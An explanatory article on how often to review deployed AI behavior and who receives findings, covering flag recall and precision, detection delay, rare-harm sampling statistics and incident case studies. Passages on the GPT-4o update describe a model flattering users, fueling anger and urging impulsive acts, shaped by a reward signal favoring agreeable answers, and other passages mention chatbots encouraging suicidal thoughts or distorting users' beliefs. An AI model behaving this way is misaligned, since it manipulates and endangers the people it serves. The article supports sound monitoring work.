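# How often to review deployed AI behavior, and who should receive the reports

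## What is decided when a review schedule is set?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after its release, while people are using it. Developers also test systems before release, but some failures appear only in real use, because those tests run in controlled settings and a model can answer the same question differently each time. When setting a review schedule, whoever runs the system decides how often to check its behavior, when a person should look, and who should receive the findings.

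Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and, in ten of them, encourages a user's suicidal thoughts (these figures are invented). The *harm rate*, the share of interactions in which a defined harm occurs, is then one in 100,000. A company can also express it as the share of users affected over a stated period. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation can read about a hundred in a working day, so reading every conversation would take 10,000 reviewers.

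Software therefore makes the first pass. An *automated check* is a measurement that software makes on every interaction, or on a sample of them, without a person reading them. Suppose the check puts a *flag*, an automated mark that a case may need a person's judgment, on one conversation in a thousand. Ten reviewers can just about read the resulting 1,000 flagged conversations a day. If eight of the ten harmful conversations are among them, the check has a *recall* of 80 percent (the share of truly harmful cases that it flags) and a *precision* of 0.8 percent (the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful). The other 992 flags are *false alarms*, alarms raised when no harm has occurred or nothing has changed. A more sensitive check might catch the missing two, but reviewers would have to read even more harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this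 division of labor, in which versions of its Claude model act as classifiers that look for particular violations in real time and people review alongside them.

Setting a review schedule also means deciding when people look. A *scheduled review* is an examination by people at a fixed interval, such as every week. A *triggered review* follows an event, such as an alarm, a complaint or a new model version. Recent frameworks call for both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a hospital example in which senior clinicians and safety teams review near-miss reports and cases where doctors overrode the software. They meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which test results expire after a set time, and a change to a component voids any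 evidence that depended on that component. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet validated this proposal.

Setting a review schedule also means deciding who hears about what a review finds. A reviewer who finds one of the ten conversations may need *escalation*, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise. *Referral* means passing it to a body outside the company, such as the police. Some findings are also *serious incidents*, events that meet a law's or code's threshold for mandatory reporting. Each law or code sets its own threshold and deadline. A useful test of the whole arrangement, from Srivastava, is whether a named owner learns of the harm early enough to act before it exceeds what the organization will tolerate. An arrangement that sends flags to a queue nobody owns fails this test, even if the flags arrive quickly.

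### Dangerous cases and changed behavior

A schedule has to let reviewers find individual dangerous cases, like the ten conversations above, and detect drift in the system as a whole. *Drift* is any change over time in how the deployed system behaves, whether it comes from the model, the software around it or its users.

Reading conversations at random can be nearly worthless for finding rare harmful conversations but excellent for detecting changes in common behavior. If the ten reviewers ignored the flags and read 1,000 random conversations a day, they would come across one of the ten harmful conversations about once in a hundred days, too rarely to help anyone in danger. But if the chatbot went from flattering users in 5 percent of conversations last week to 10 percent today, the reviewers would notice within a day. Their daily count of flattering conversations would rise from about 50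 to about 100, and chance typically moves that count by only seven or so. Flags are poorly suited to detecting this change, because a single flattering reply would rarely be flagged.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's behavioral tests had generally looked good before launch, and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Running the existing tests every hour would not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy.

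Some harms fall between the two jobs. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same either way. Anthropic uses software to summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries, so that human reviewers can see the pattern of use. The harm here is visible only across an account or group of accounts, and only after some time has passed.

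A company needs a check that runs all the time to catch individual danger, and a person who can respond quickly, since the conversation may be over in minutes. To detect drift, it needs to take measurements at intervals and after every update, and compare them with earlier ones. It can do this with a *control chart*, a tool from industrial quality control that tracks a plot or statistic against limits and raises an alarm when a process has probably changed.

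Users often notice a change first, but their complaints are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant in the spring of 2026. Reports of worse answers reached the company in early March. At first its staff struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and could not reproduce the problems through internal use or tests. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Drug safety specialists call information at this stage a *signal*, meaning that it suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and warrants investigation, but falls well short of proof.

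### Where the time goes

*Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harm or a change and the moment someone who can act learns of it. It has three parts: the time until the event is flagged, the time until a person judges the flag, and the time until that judgment reaches someone who can act. The harm continues while that person decides, acts and waits for the action to take effect, so its total duration includes this fourth interval.

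Suppose a single fault causes all ten of the chatbot's harmful conversations each day. The automated check runs every night. An event at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between checks, which here is half a day. Flags then wait three days in the reviewers' queue. Confirmed findings go to a meeting held every two weeks, which adds seven days on average, and fixes go out in a weekly release, which adds another three and a half.

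| Step | Original arrangement | Instant check | Direct line to someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to flag | 0.5 days | 0 days | 0.5 days |
| Flag to human judgment | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Judgment to the person who can act | 7 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| Decision and action to effect | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Total | 14 days | 13.5 days | 8 days |
| Harmful conversations in that time | 140 | 135 | 80 |

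Making the check instantaneous spares five users. Replacing the fortnightly meeting with a colleague whom reviewers can reach within a day spares sixty and needs no new software. Speeding up the check is worthwhile, however, if it can act without a person, for instance by blocking a reply before the user sees it, because the cases it catches then skip the later steps. Automatic blocking suits harms that software can recognize in one exchange, but it does little about faults that nobody has yet described.

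People carry out most of the slow steps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. In those sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the configuration and most of the investigation. The review counts how often sources describe each practice, but it does not measure how long the stages take.

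According to OpenAI, the company began rolling out the sycophantic update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday they began returning users to the older version. Recognizing the problem took about three days, the first fix took a matter of hours, and the full rollback took about 24 hours once it began. Expert testers had given the earliest warning before the launch. It had reached the people who could act, but they gave it too little weight.

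The delays at Anthropic had several causes. The company lowered the coding assistant's default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7, 34 days later. Users had complained soon after the change, but the company first tried notices and a clearer effort selector, so it spent most of that time deciding what to do. A caching bug introduced on March 26 lasted 15 days. It made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. On April 16 the company added an instruction to write more briefly, which it removed on April 20. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop in performance. These faults affected quality and endangered nobody, but a similar change that was dangerous would have been just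 as hard to diagnose.

Organizations need to measure the delay to manage it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each organization set a target for its mean time to detection, in proportion to the risk, and decide in advance what happens if it misses the target, such as an external audit. The mean excludes incidents that nobody ever finds, so the paper also recommends reducing the chance of undetected incidents. Automated monitors alone will not find them all. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Organizations therefore also need a complaints channel and someone to read it on a schedule.

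### An open question among practitioners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far collected the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI, but has not settled how often to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, industry, academia and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes, and the project sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The result was six categories of monitoring, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale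 effects are.

The open questions include how often to monitor, who is responsible for monitoring, and who is responsible for putting incidents right. One participant asked whether "continuous" means continuous. Another asked who can act if monitoring finds anything, and a third found it unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. These last two complaints concern the later parts of the delay described above, which faster checks do not shorten. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of March 9, 2026, includes monitoring cadence among the five open questions it highlights, along with the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring.

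The document records what practitioners said and what the literature contained up to June 2025. It does not test one schedule against another. Later work has not filled this gap. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. A company choosing between weekly and monthly reviews therefore has no body of trials to consult and has to work out the interval from its own circumstances.

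### What the schedule depends on

Participants in the NIST workshops also asked which factors should determine cadence. Three quantities do most of the work.

The rarer a harm is, the more conversations a company must check before it can expect to find a case. If the harm occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, finding none in a few hundred is almost no evidence that it is absent. Srivastava argues that monitoring effort should depend on a harm's consequences as well as its frequency. Ten encouragements to suicide a day justify a standing team, but ten wrong restaurant addresses do not.

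The faster a system's behavior drifts, the sooner a past review stops being informative. Anthropic introduced and reversed all three of its changes within 47 days, so quarterly reviews could have missed the whole episode and found only normal behavior before and after it. Long intervals could work for a system if neither it nor its users ever changed, but few deployed chatbots are like that, so a new version should start a review even when none is scheduled.

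Reviewer capacity, the number of cases that people can judge properly in the time available, constrains every other decision. Suppose the company makes its check more sensitive and the daily flags rise from 1,000 to 2,000, while the same ten reviewers still read 1,000. After a week, 7,000 flags are waiting. If reviewers take them in order, a new flag waits seven days for a human judgment, and that wait grows by a day each day. The software now misses fewer cases, but a person in danger waits longer for a reviewer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations set tolerances for false alarms and missed cases, and adjust their thresholds monthly or quarterly and after major changes to the system. For the chatbot, that means taking the number of reviewers into account when setting the number of flags, and having reviewers read the most urgent flags first.

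## How many conversations must be checked to see a rare harm?

If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, one conversation picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one case on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63 percent, because some samples contain more than one case and over a third contain none. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes a sample of about 30,000 conversations.

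| Harm rate | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks | 30,000 checks | 300,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 26% | 95% |

Ten reviewers who together read 1,000 conversations a day would need a month to be fairly sure of seeing the one-in-10,000 harm, and ten months for a harm of one in 100,000. The formula also assumes that they draw conversations at random from all the traffic and recognize every harmful case they read. If they recognize only half the cases, they need twice as many conversations. A sample from a single afternoon can miss a harm that occurs mostly at night, however large the sample is.

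Measuring how often a rare harm occurs requires checking more conversations than finding one case does. When a sample contains k cases, chance typically shifts that count by about the square root of k, so ten cases give the rate to within roughly a third of the true value, and a hundred cases to within roughly a tenth. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that an event with a rate of about one in 100,000 requires a sample of around a million, which would yield about ten cases.

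### When a search finds nothing

Suppose reviewers read n conversations and find no case of the harm. The usual 95 percent upper limit on the harm's rate is the value of p at which they would have had only a 5 percent chance of finding none, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

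If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is about one in 100. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that allows up to 10,000 harmful ones. If they check 30,000 and find no harm, the limit falls to about 100 a day.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient had during a drug's trials, and they prefer it in their guidance to frequencies calculated from the reports that doctors and patients send in later. The drawback is that the limit can be far above the true rate. If reviewers read 30,000 conversations and find no case of a harm, the limit is one in 10,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. The rule also applies to subgroups, with the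 subgroup's own count as n. If teenagers account for 5 percent of those 30,000 conversations, n is 1,500 and the limit for teenagers is one in 500.

By the same rule, a clean record before launch is weak reassurance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much. A company that runs 100,000 test conversations without a failure can still expect up to 30 failures per million conversations after launch, assuming the tests resembled real use.

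### Correcting for the check's mistakes

Software can check every conversation, which removes the sampling problem but adds classification errors. To work out the true rate of harm, reviewers need to know the software's recall and its *specificity*, the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

The check flags some real cases and some harmless conversations, so:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

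Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a check with 90 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity flags 0.12 percent of conversations. The true rate of harm is then 0.0002 / 0.899, or about 0.02 percent. In a million conversations, the check flags 1,200, of which about 1,000 are false alarms and 200 are real, and it misses another 22 real cases. Reporting 0.12 percent as the rate of harm would overstate it more than fivefold.

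This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to narrow that interval by choosing which examples humans label.

When a harm is rare, its estimated rate is very sensitive to errors in the check's specificity. A company estimates specificity by running the check on conversations that people have judged harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 trigger a false alarm, the estimate is 99.9 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 99.82 to 99.95 percent because of chance. Over that range, the corrected rate in the example runs from zero to 0.08 percent, compared with a central estimate of 0.022 percent. An error in recall matters much less. Lowering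 recall from 90 to 80 percent raises the corrected rate only from 0.022 to 0.025 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can become very wide when a check does little better than guessing, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (recall + specificity − 1). A check for a rare harm can do much better than guessing and still give a useless answer, because the numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, and the two are nearly equal.

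*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a labeled set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper then applies those error rates to 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between two human reviewers, which the labeled set did not cover. It describes this transfer as plausible but untested. For a rare harm, 94 negative examples would be far too few. Even if the model raised no false alarms on them, by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, 150 times the true rate in the example above.

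The human labels are uncertain too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating the model's replies to distressed users agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Recall and specificity measure agreement with labels like these, so some of the software's apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the experts.

### Reading more where harm is likelier

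Instead of reading at random, a company can divide its logs into groups (strata) by the score that the automated check gave each conversation, and read a larger share of the high scorers. It then corrects for the imbalance by weighting. If reviewers read half of a group, each case they find there counts as two, and if they read an eighth, it counts as eight. Here is an invented example with a million conversations:

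| Score | Conversations | Read | Harmful cases found | Weight of each case | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Low | 979,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 979 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 42 | | 96 |

The estimate is 96 cases, just under one in 10,000. A purely random sample of 4,000 would probably have contained no case at all.

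The same idea works on a model's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a second model, chosen to produce harmful replies more often, and then reweights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Reviewers can use this method to estimate how often a model would respond badly to one worrying prompt they found in the logs, but not how often users send such prompts.

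The table's estimate of 96 harmful conversations depends on trusting the check's low scores. By the rule of three, reading 1,000 of the 979,000 low-scoring conversations and finding no harm still allows for about 2,900 harmful ones, thirty times the whole estimate. A standard rule called Neyman allocation divides the reading in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites recent work that adapts this rule to language models. If only four low-scoring conversations were harmful, the rule would assign about 70 percent of the reading, or 2,800 conversations, to that group. This is a poor practical plan because those readings would find one of the four only about once in a hundred attempts, but it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations.

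Reading some of the low-scoring conversations is still worthwhile because it can reveal a relatively common harm that the check misses. If such a harm occurs in one low-scoring conversation in 300, reading 1,000 of them has a 96 percent chance of turning up an example. Finding none in thirty rounds of 1,000 readings would lower the upper limit on its rate to about 100 cases per million, provided that the system had not changed in the meantime.

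Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a blind spot of this kind in their own company's product, an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automated gate meant to stop faulty versions flagged none of the conversations. Using the rule of three, they put the upper limit of the gate's recall at 13 percent. A language model graded each conversation and often noted a suspected bug, but nobody had connected its grades to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The correction formula could not have corrected the measurement, because an observed rate of zero gives no information about the true rate. Only people reading unflagged conversations could have discovered the fault. The study was small and covered a single product, so its recall figures may not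 apply elsewhere.

Testers can also measure recall directly by planting conversations known to be dangerous. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent alert arrived. With no alerts from twelve accounts, the exact 95 percent upper limit on the alert rate is 22 percent (3/n is too rough for samples below about 30). According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article about a Reuters report, OpenAI disputed the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none received a timely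 alert. Planted conversations measure recall only if the test accounts are set up like real users' accounts.

### Published harm rates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new rates. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude risk "disempowering" users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments or taking over their personal decisions.

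| What the company estimated | Weekly users | Messages | Conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | – | OpenAI |
| Indicators of suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | – | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | – | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | – | – | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
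| Severe vulnerability of the user | – | – | about 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | – | – | 0.048% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that the user took an action out of line with their values | – | – | 0.018% | Sharma and colleagues |

These rates are hard to compare because their denominators differ. One alarming message among hundreds is enough to include a user in the weekly count, but it barely changes the message rate. The definitions in the suicide row also differ, since the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

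The OpenAI figures also describe the state of users rather than the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI reported that an update cut undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent, but it did not publish the rate before or after the update. Its test scores cannot supply those rates because the company chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many people in distress received a bad answer.

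OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low rates. It gave the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The warning applies to OpenAI's own numbers, since a false-alarm rate of 0.07 percent would be enough to produce its psychosis figure without any real cases. OpenAI did not publish the recall or specificity of its detection.

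Anthropic's study describes its method in much more detail. Sharma and colleagues took 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude.ai's consumer traffic between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model discarded those that looked irrelevant, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,233 for severity. Because the sample is so large, chance introduces little error, and the 95 percent interval for the rate of adopted beliefs is 0.045 to 0.052 percent.

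That interval doesn't account for the models' mistakes. In a separate test, the first model wrongly discarded about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make a rate about an eighth too low. False alarms are a bigger unknown. The researchers compared the larger model with a human labeler on 350 ratings from 50 conversations, deliberately including many that looked severe, and the two matched exactly 74 percent of the time. Even if none of the 350 had been a false "severe", the rule of three would allow a false-alarm rate of nearly 1 percent, or about 940 of the 110,233 conversations, while the study's headline figure of 0.076 percent corresponds to about 1,140. Other errors would make the figure too low, since a user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. The researchers caution against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

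The study also found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A company could therefore divide its logs by topic as well as by score when choosing which conversations to read.

### Individual cases or a rate over weeks

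The expected number of cases is the harm rate multiplied by the volume. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. If the rates of October 2025 still hold, about 1.5 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A clinic's chatbot with 500 conversations a day and a harm rate of one in 10,000 would produce one case every 20 days on average. About seven weeks in ten would have no cases, and most of the others would have just one, so a chart of the weekly rate would be of little use. Five people could instead read every conversation.

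Multiplying again by severity gives a rough measure of total damage, which helps show how much effort a harm deserves. Suppose a company judges that encouraging suicide is 10,000 times as bad as flattering a user. Ten encouragements of suicide a day would then count as 100,000 units of harm, and 50,000 flattering replies as 50,000. These weights are invented, and any real ones would be a matter of judgment. Both harms would deserve serious effort, but of different kinds. A person should review each encouragement of suicide immediately, but reading 50,000 flattering replies at five minutes each would take over 4,000 hours and help almost nobody. For flattery, the company needs to know what share of replies is affected and whether that share is rising, so that it can fix the model for everyone.

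Child sexual abuse should be handled case by case whatever its rate, because each report may concern a real child and investigators can act on it without knowing how common such abuse is. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. The page doesn't say how many users or conversations the reports came from, so a rise in the count could mean more abuse, more users or better detection.

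Disempowerment is mostly best tracked over weeks, because a single transcript often doesn't show what the user did next. A weekly sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 1,140 severe cases of belief distortion, and a 10% rise would probably stand out from chance within a week. A sample of 10,000 would contain seven or eight, and even a doubling could be chance. Errors in the check also matter less for tracking than for a one-off estimate, because a constant false-alarm rate adds roughly the same number of cases every week. But tracking fails if the check changes, and OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones for this reason. A company in that position can run both versions of the check on the same conversations to see how much of the change in results comes from the check.

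Some severe harms occur in too many conversations for people to read them all. If each reviewer read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, 3,000 reviewers would need a week to cover 1.5 million users, even with one conversation per user and no false alarms. The company then has to use software to prioritize users for review. It also has to track the overall rate of harm, because most cases will never reach a reviewer.

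## How fast does the behavior of a deployed model change?

A review describes how a system behaved when the reviewers took their sample. The company relies on that result until the next review and also uses it as a *baseline*, an earlier measurement to compare later ones against. Both uses assume that behavior has stayed roughly the same since then. How long that assumption holds depends on how the system drifts.

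Behavior can change overnight when an engineer replaces the model or edits its instructions. It can also shift a little with each release, until the shifts add up to a large change. It can change even when the software stays the same, because new people start using it or existing users start asking for different things.

Many changes in behavior happen without any change to the model itself. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from changes to the system around it, such as its prompt, its safety classifiers or the rules that route requests to servers. They also count differences between products, such as a chatbot switching to another model partway through a session. A company that logs only new model versions will miss most of these changes.

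### Sudden changes

Editing a model's system prompt can change all of its answers at once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was just as sudden, but according to OpenAI it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

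In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first fault to August 5, when a routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next word. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and complaints rose sharply. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

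The routing error therefore ran for 24 days before complaints spiked. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would have caught it little sooner. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day and normally judge 50 of them poor, with random variation of about seven. Even if every misrouted request produced a visibly poor answer, a fault affecting 0.8 percent of conversations would add only about eight poor ones. At 16 percent it would add about 150, and the reviewers would notice the same day. The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

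Several things slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One bug was so erratic that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes, so they did not immediately link the jump on August 29 to that day's traffic change. Privacy limits were another obstacle, as Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs, according to Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

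The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 show how a company's own setup can hide a change from its staff. The caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and internal use. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Users had better evidence, and one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version and that it will release riskier changes gradually.

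These are the dates for four of the faults, from the companies' own accounts:

| Fault | Start | First sign | Problem identified | Main fix | Start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | April 24, 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | April 27 | Prompt changed April 27, rollback finished about April 29 | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Jump in complaints on August 29 | By September 4 | September 4, with the rollout finished by September 18 | 30 days |
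| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | Complaints in late August | September 2 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Complaints, mixed with those about an earlier change | After more than a week of investigation | April 10 | 15 days |

OpenAI knew which release to reverse, so it could start the rollback before it understood the cause. Anthropic's engineers had to find the cause first, because they couldn't link the complaints to a particular change. A dated log of every change to prompts, servers and settings would shorten that search, even if it didn't help anyone notice the problem sooner.

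### Slow movement across releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew over several model releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and the company found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

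The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A reward signal designed to encourage the personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words. The behavior then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI used text written by its models to train later ones. The company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it showed the same behavior.

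Goblins are harmless, but a tendency to encourage delusions could spread in the same way. A company can miss this if it compares each release only with the one before. If an unwanted behavior becomes 10 percent more common with each of six releases, each increase looks small, but the total is 77 percent. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the total increase. Breaking the results down by setting helps too, because a sharp rise among 2.5 percent of responses can barely change the average.

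### Changes in who uses the system and how

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated squad on the Codex team spent a week solely on proposing and testing explanations. The team found no single large fault that explained a steady decline. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected under 0.25 percent of sessions.

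This was partly because people had changed how they worked. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation, clears it and continues from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more external tools. Testing Codex on a fixed set of short tasks would have shown none of this, because the tasks would have stayed the same.

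A change in users can also raise or lower a harm rate on its own. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships than in those about software. Suppose a chatbot has only two kinds of conversation, with harm rates of 8 and 1 percent. If the riskier kind grows from 5 to 10 percent of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.35 to 1.7 percent, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The company should still care, because more people are affected, but retraining the model to undo a recent change would be a mistake.

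To tell whether the system or the way people use it has changed, a company can send the system the same prompts every week. It can also calculate the harm rate for each topic and combine the rates using last month's mix of topics. If this adjusted rate stays flat while the raw rate rises, the mix of users or topics has probably changed. The adjustment can miss changes within a topic, such as users becoming more distressed.

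### One agent over five months

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) estimated the speed of drift in a single deployed system, Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. From late March to August 24, 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. The scoring form covered nine areas, including delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation, and the researchers averaged these into an index. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data or audio badly out of sync with the video.

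The scores depended heavily on who gave them. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second joined on May 21 and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between one interview's score and the average. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised that to 16.2 percent.

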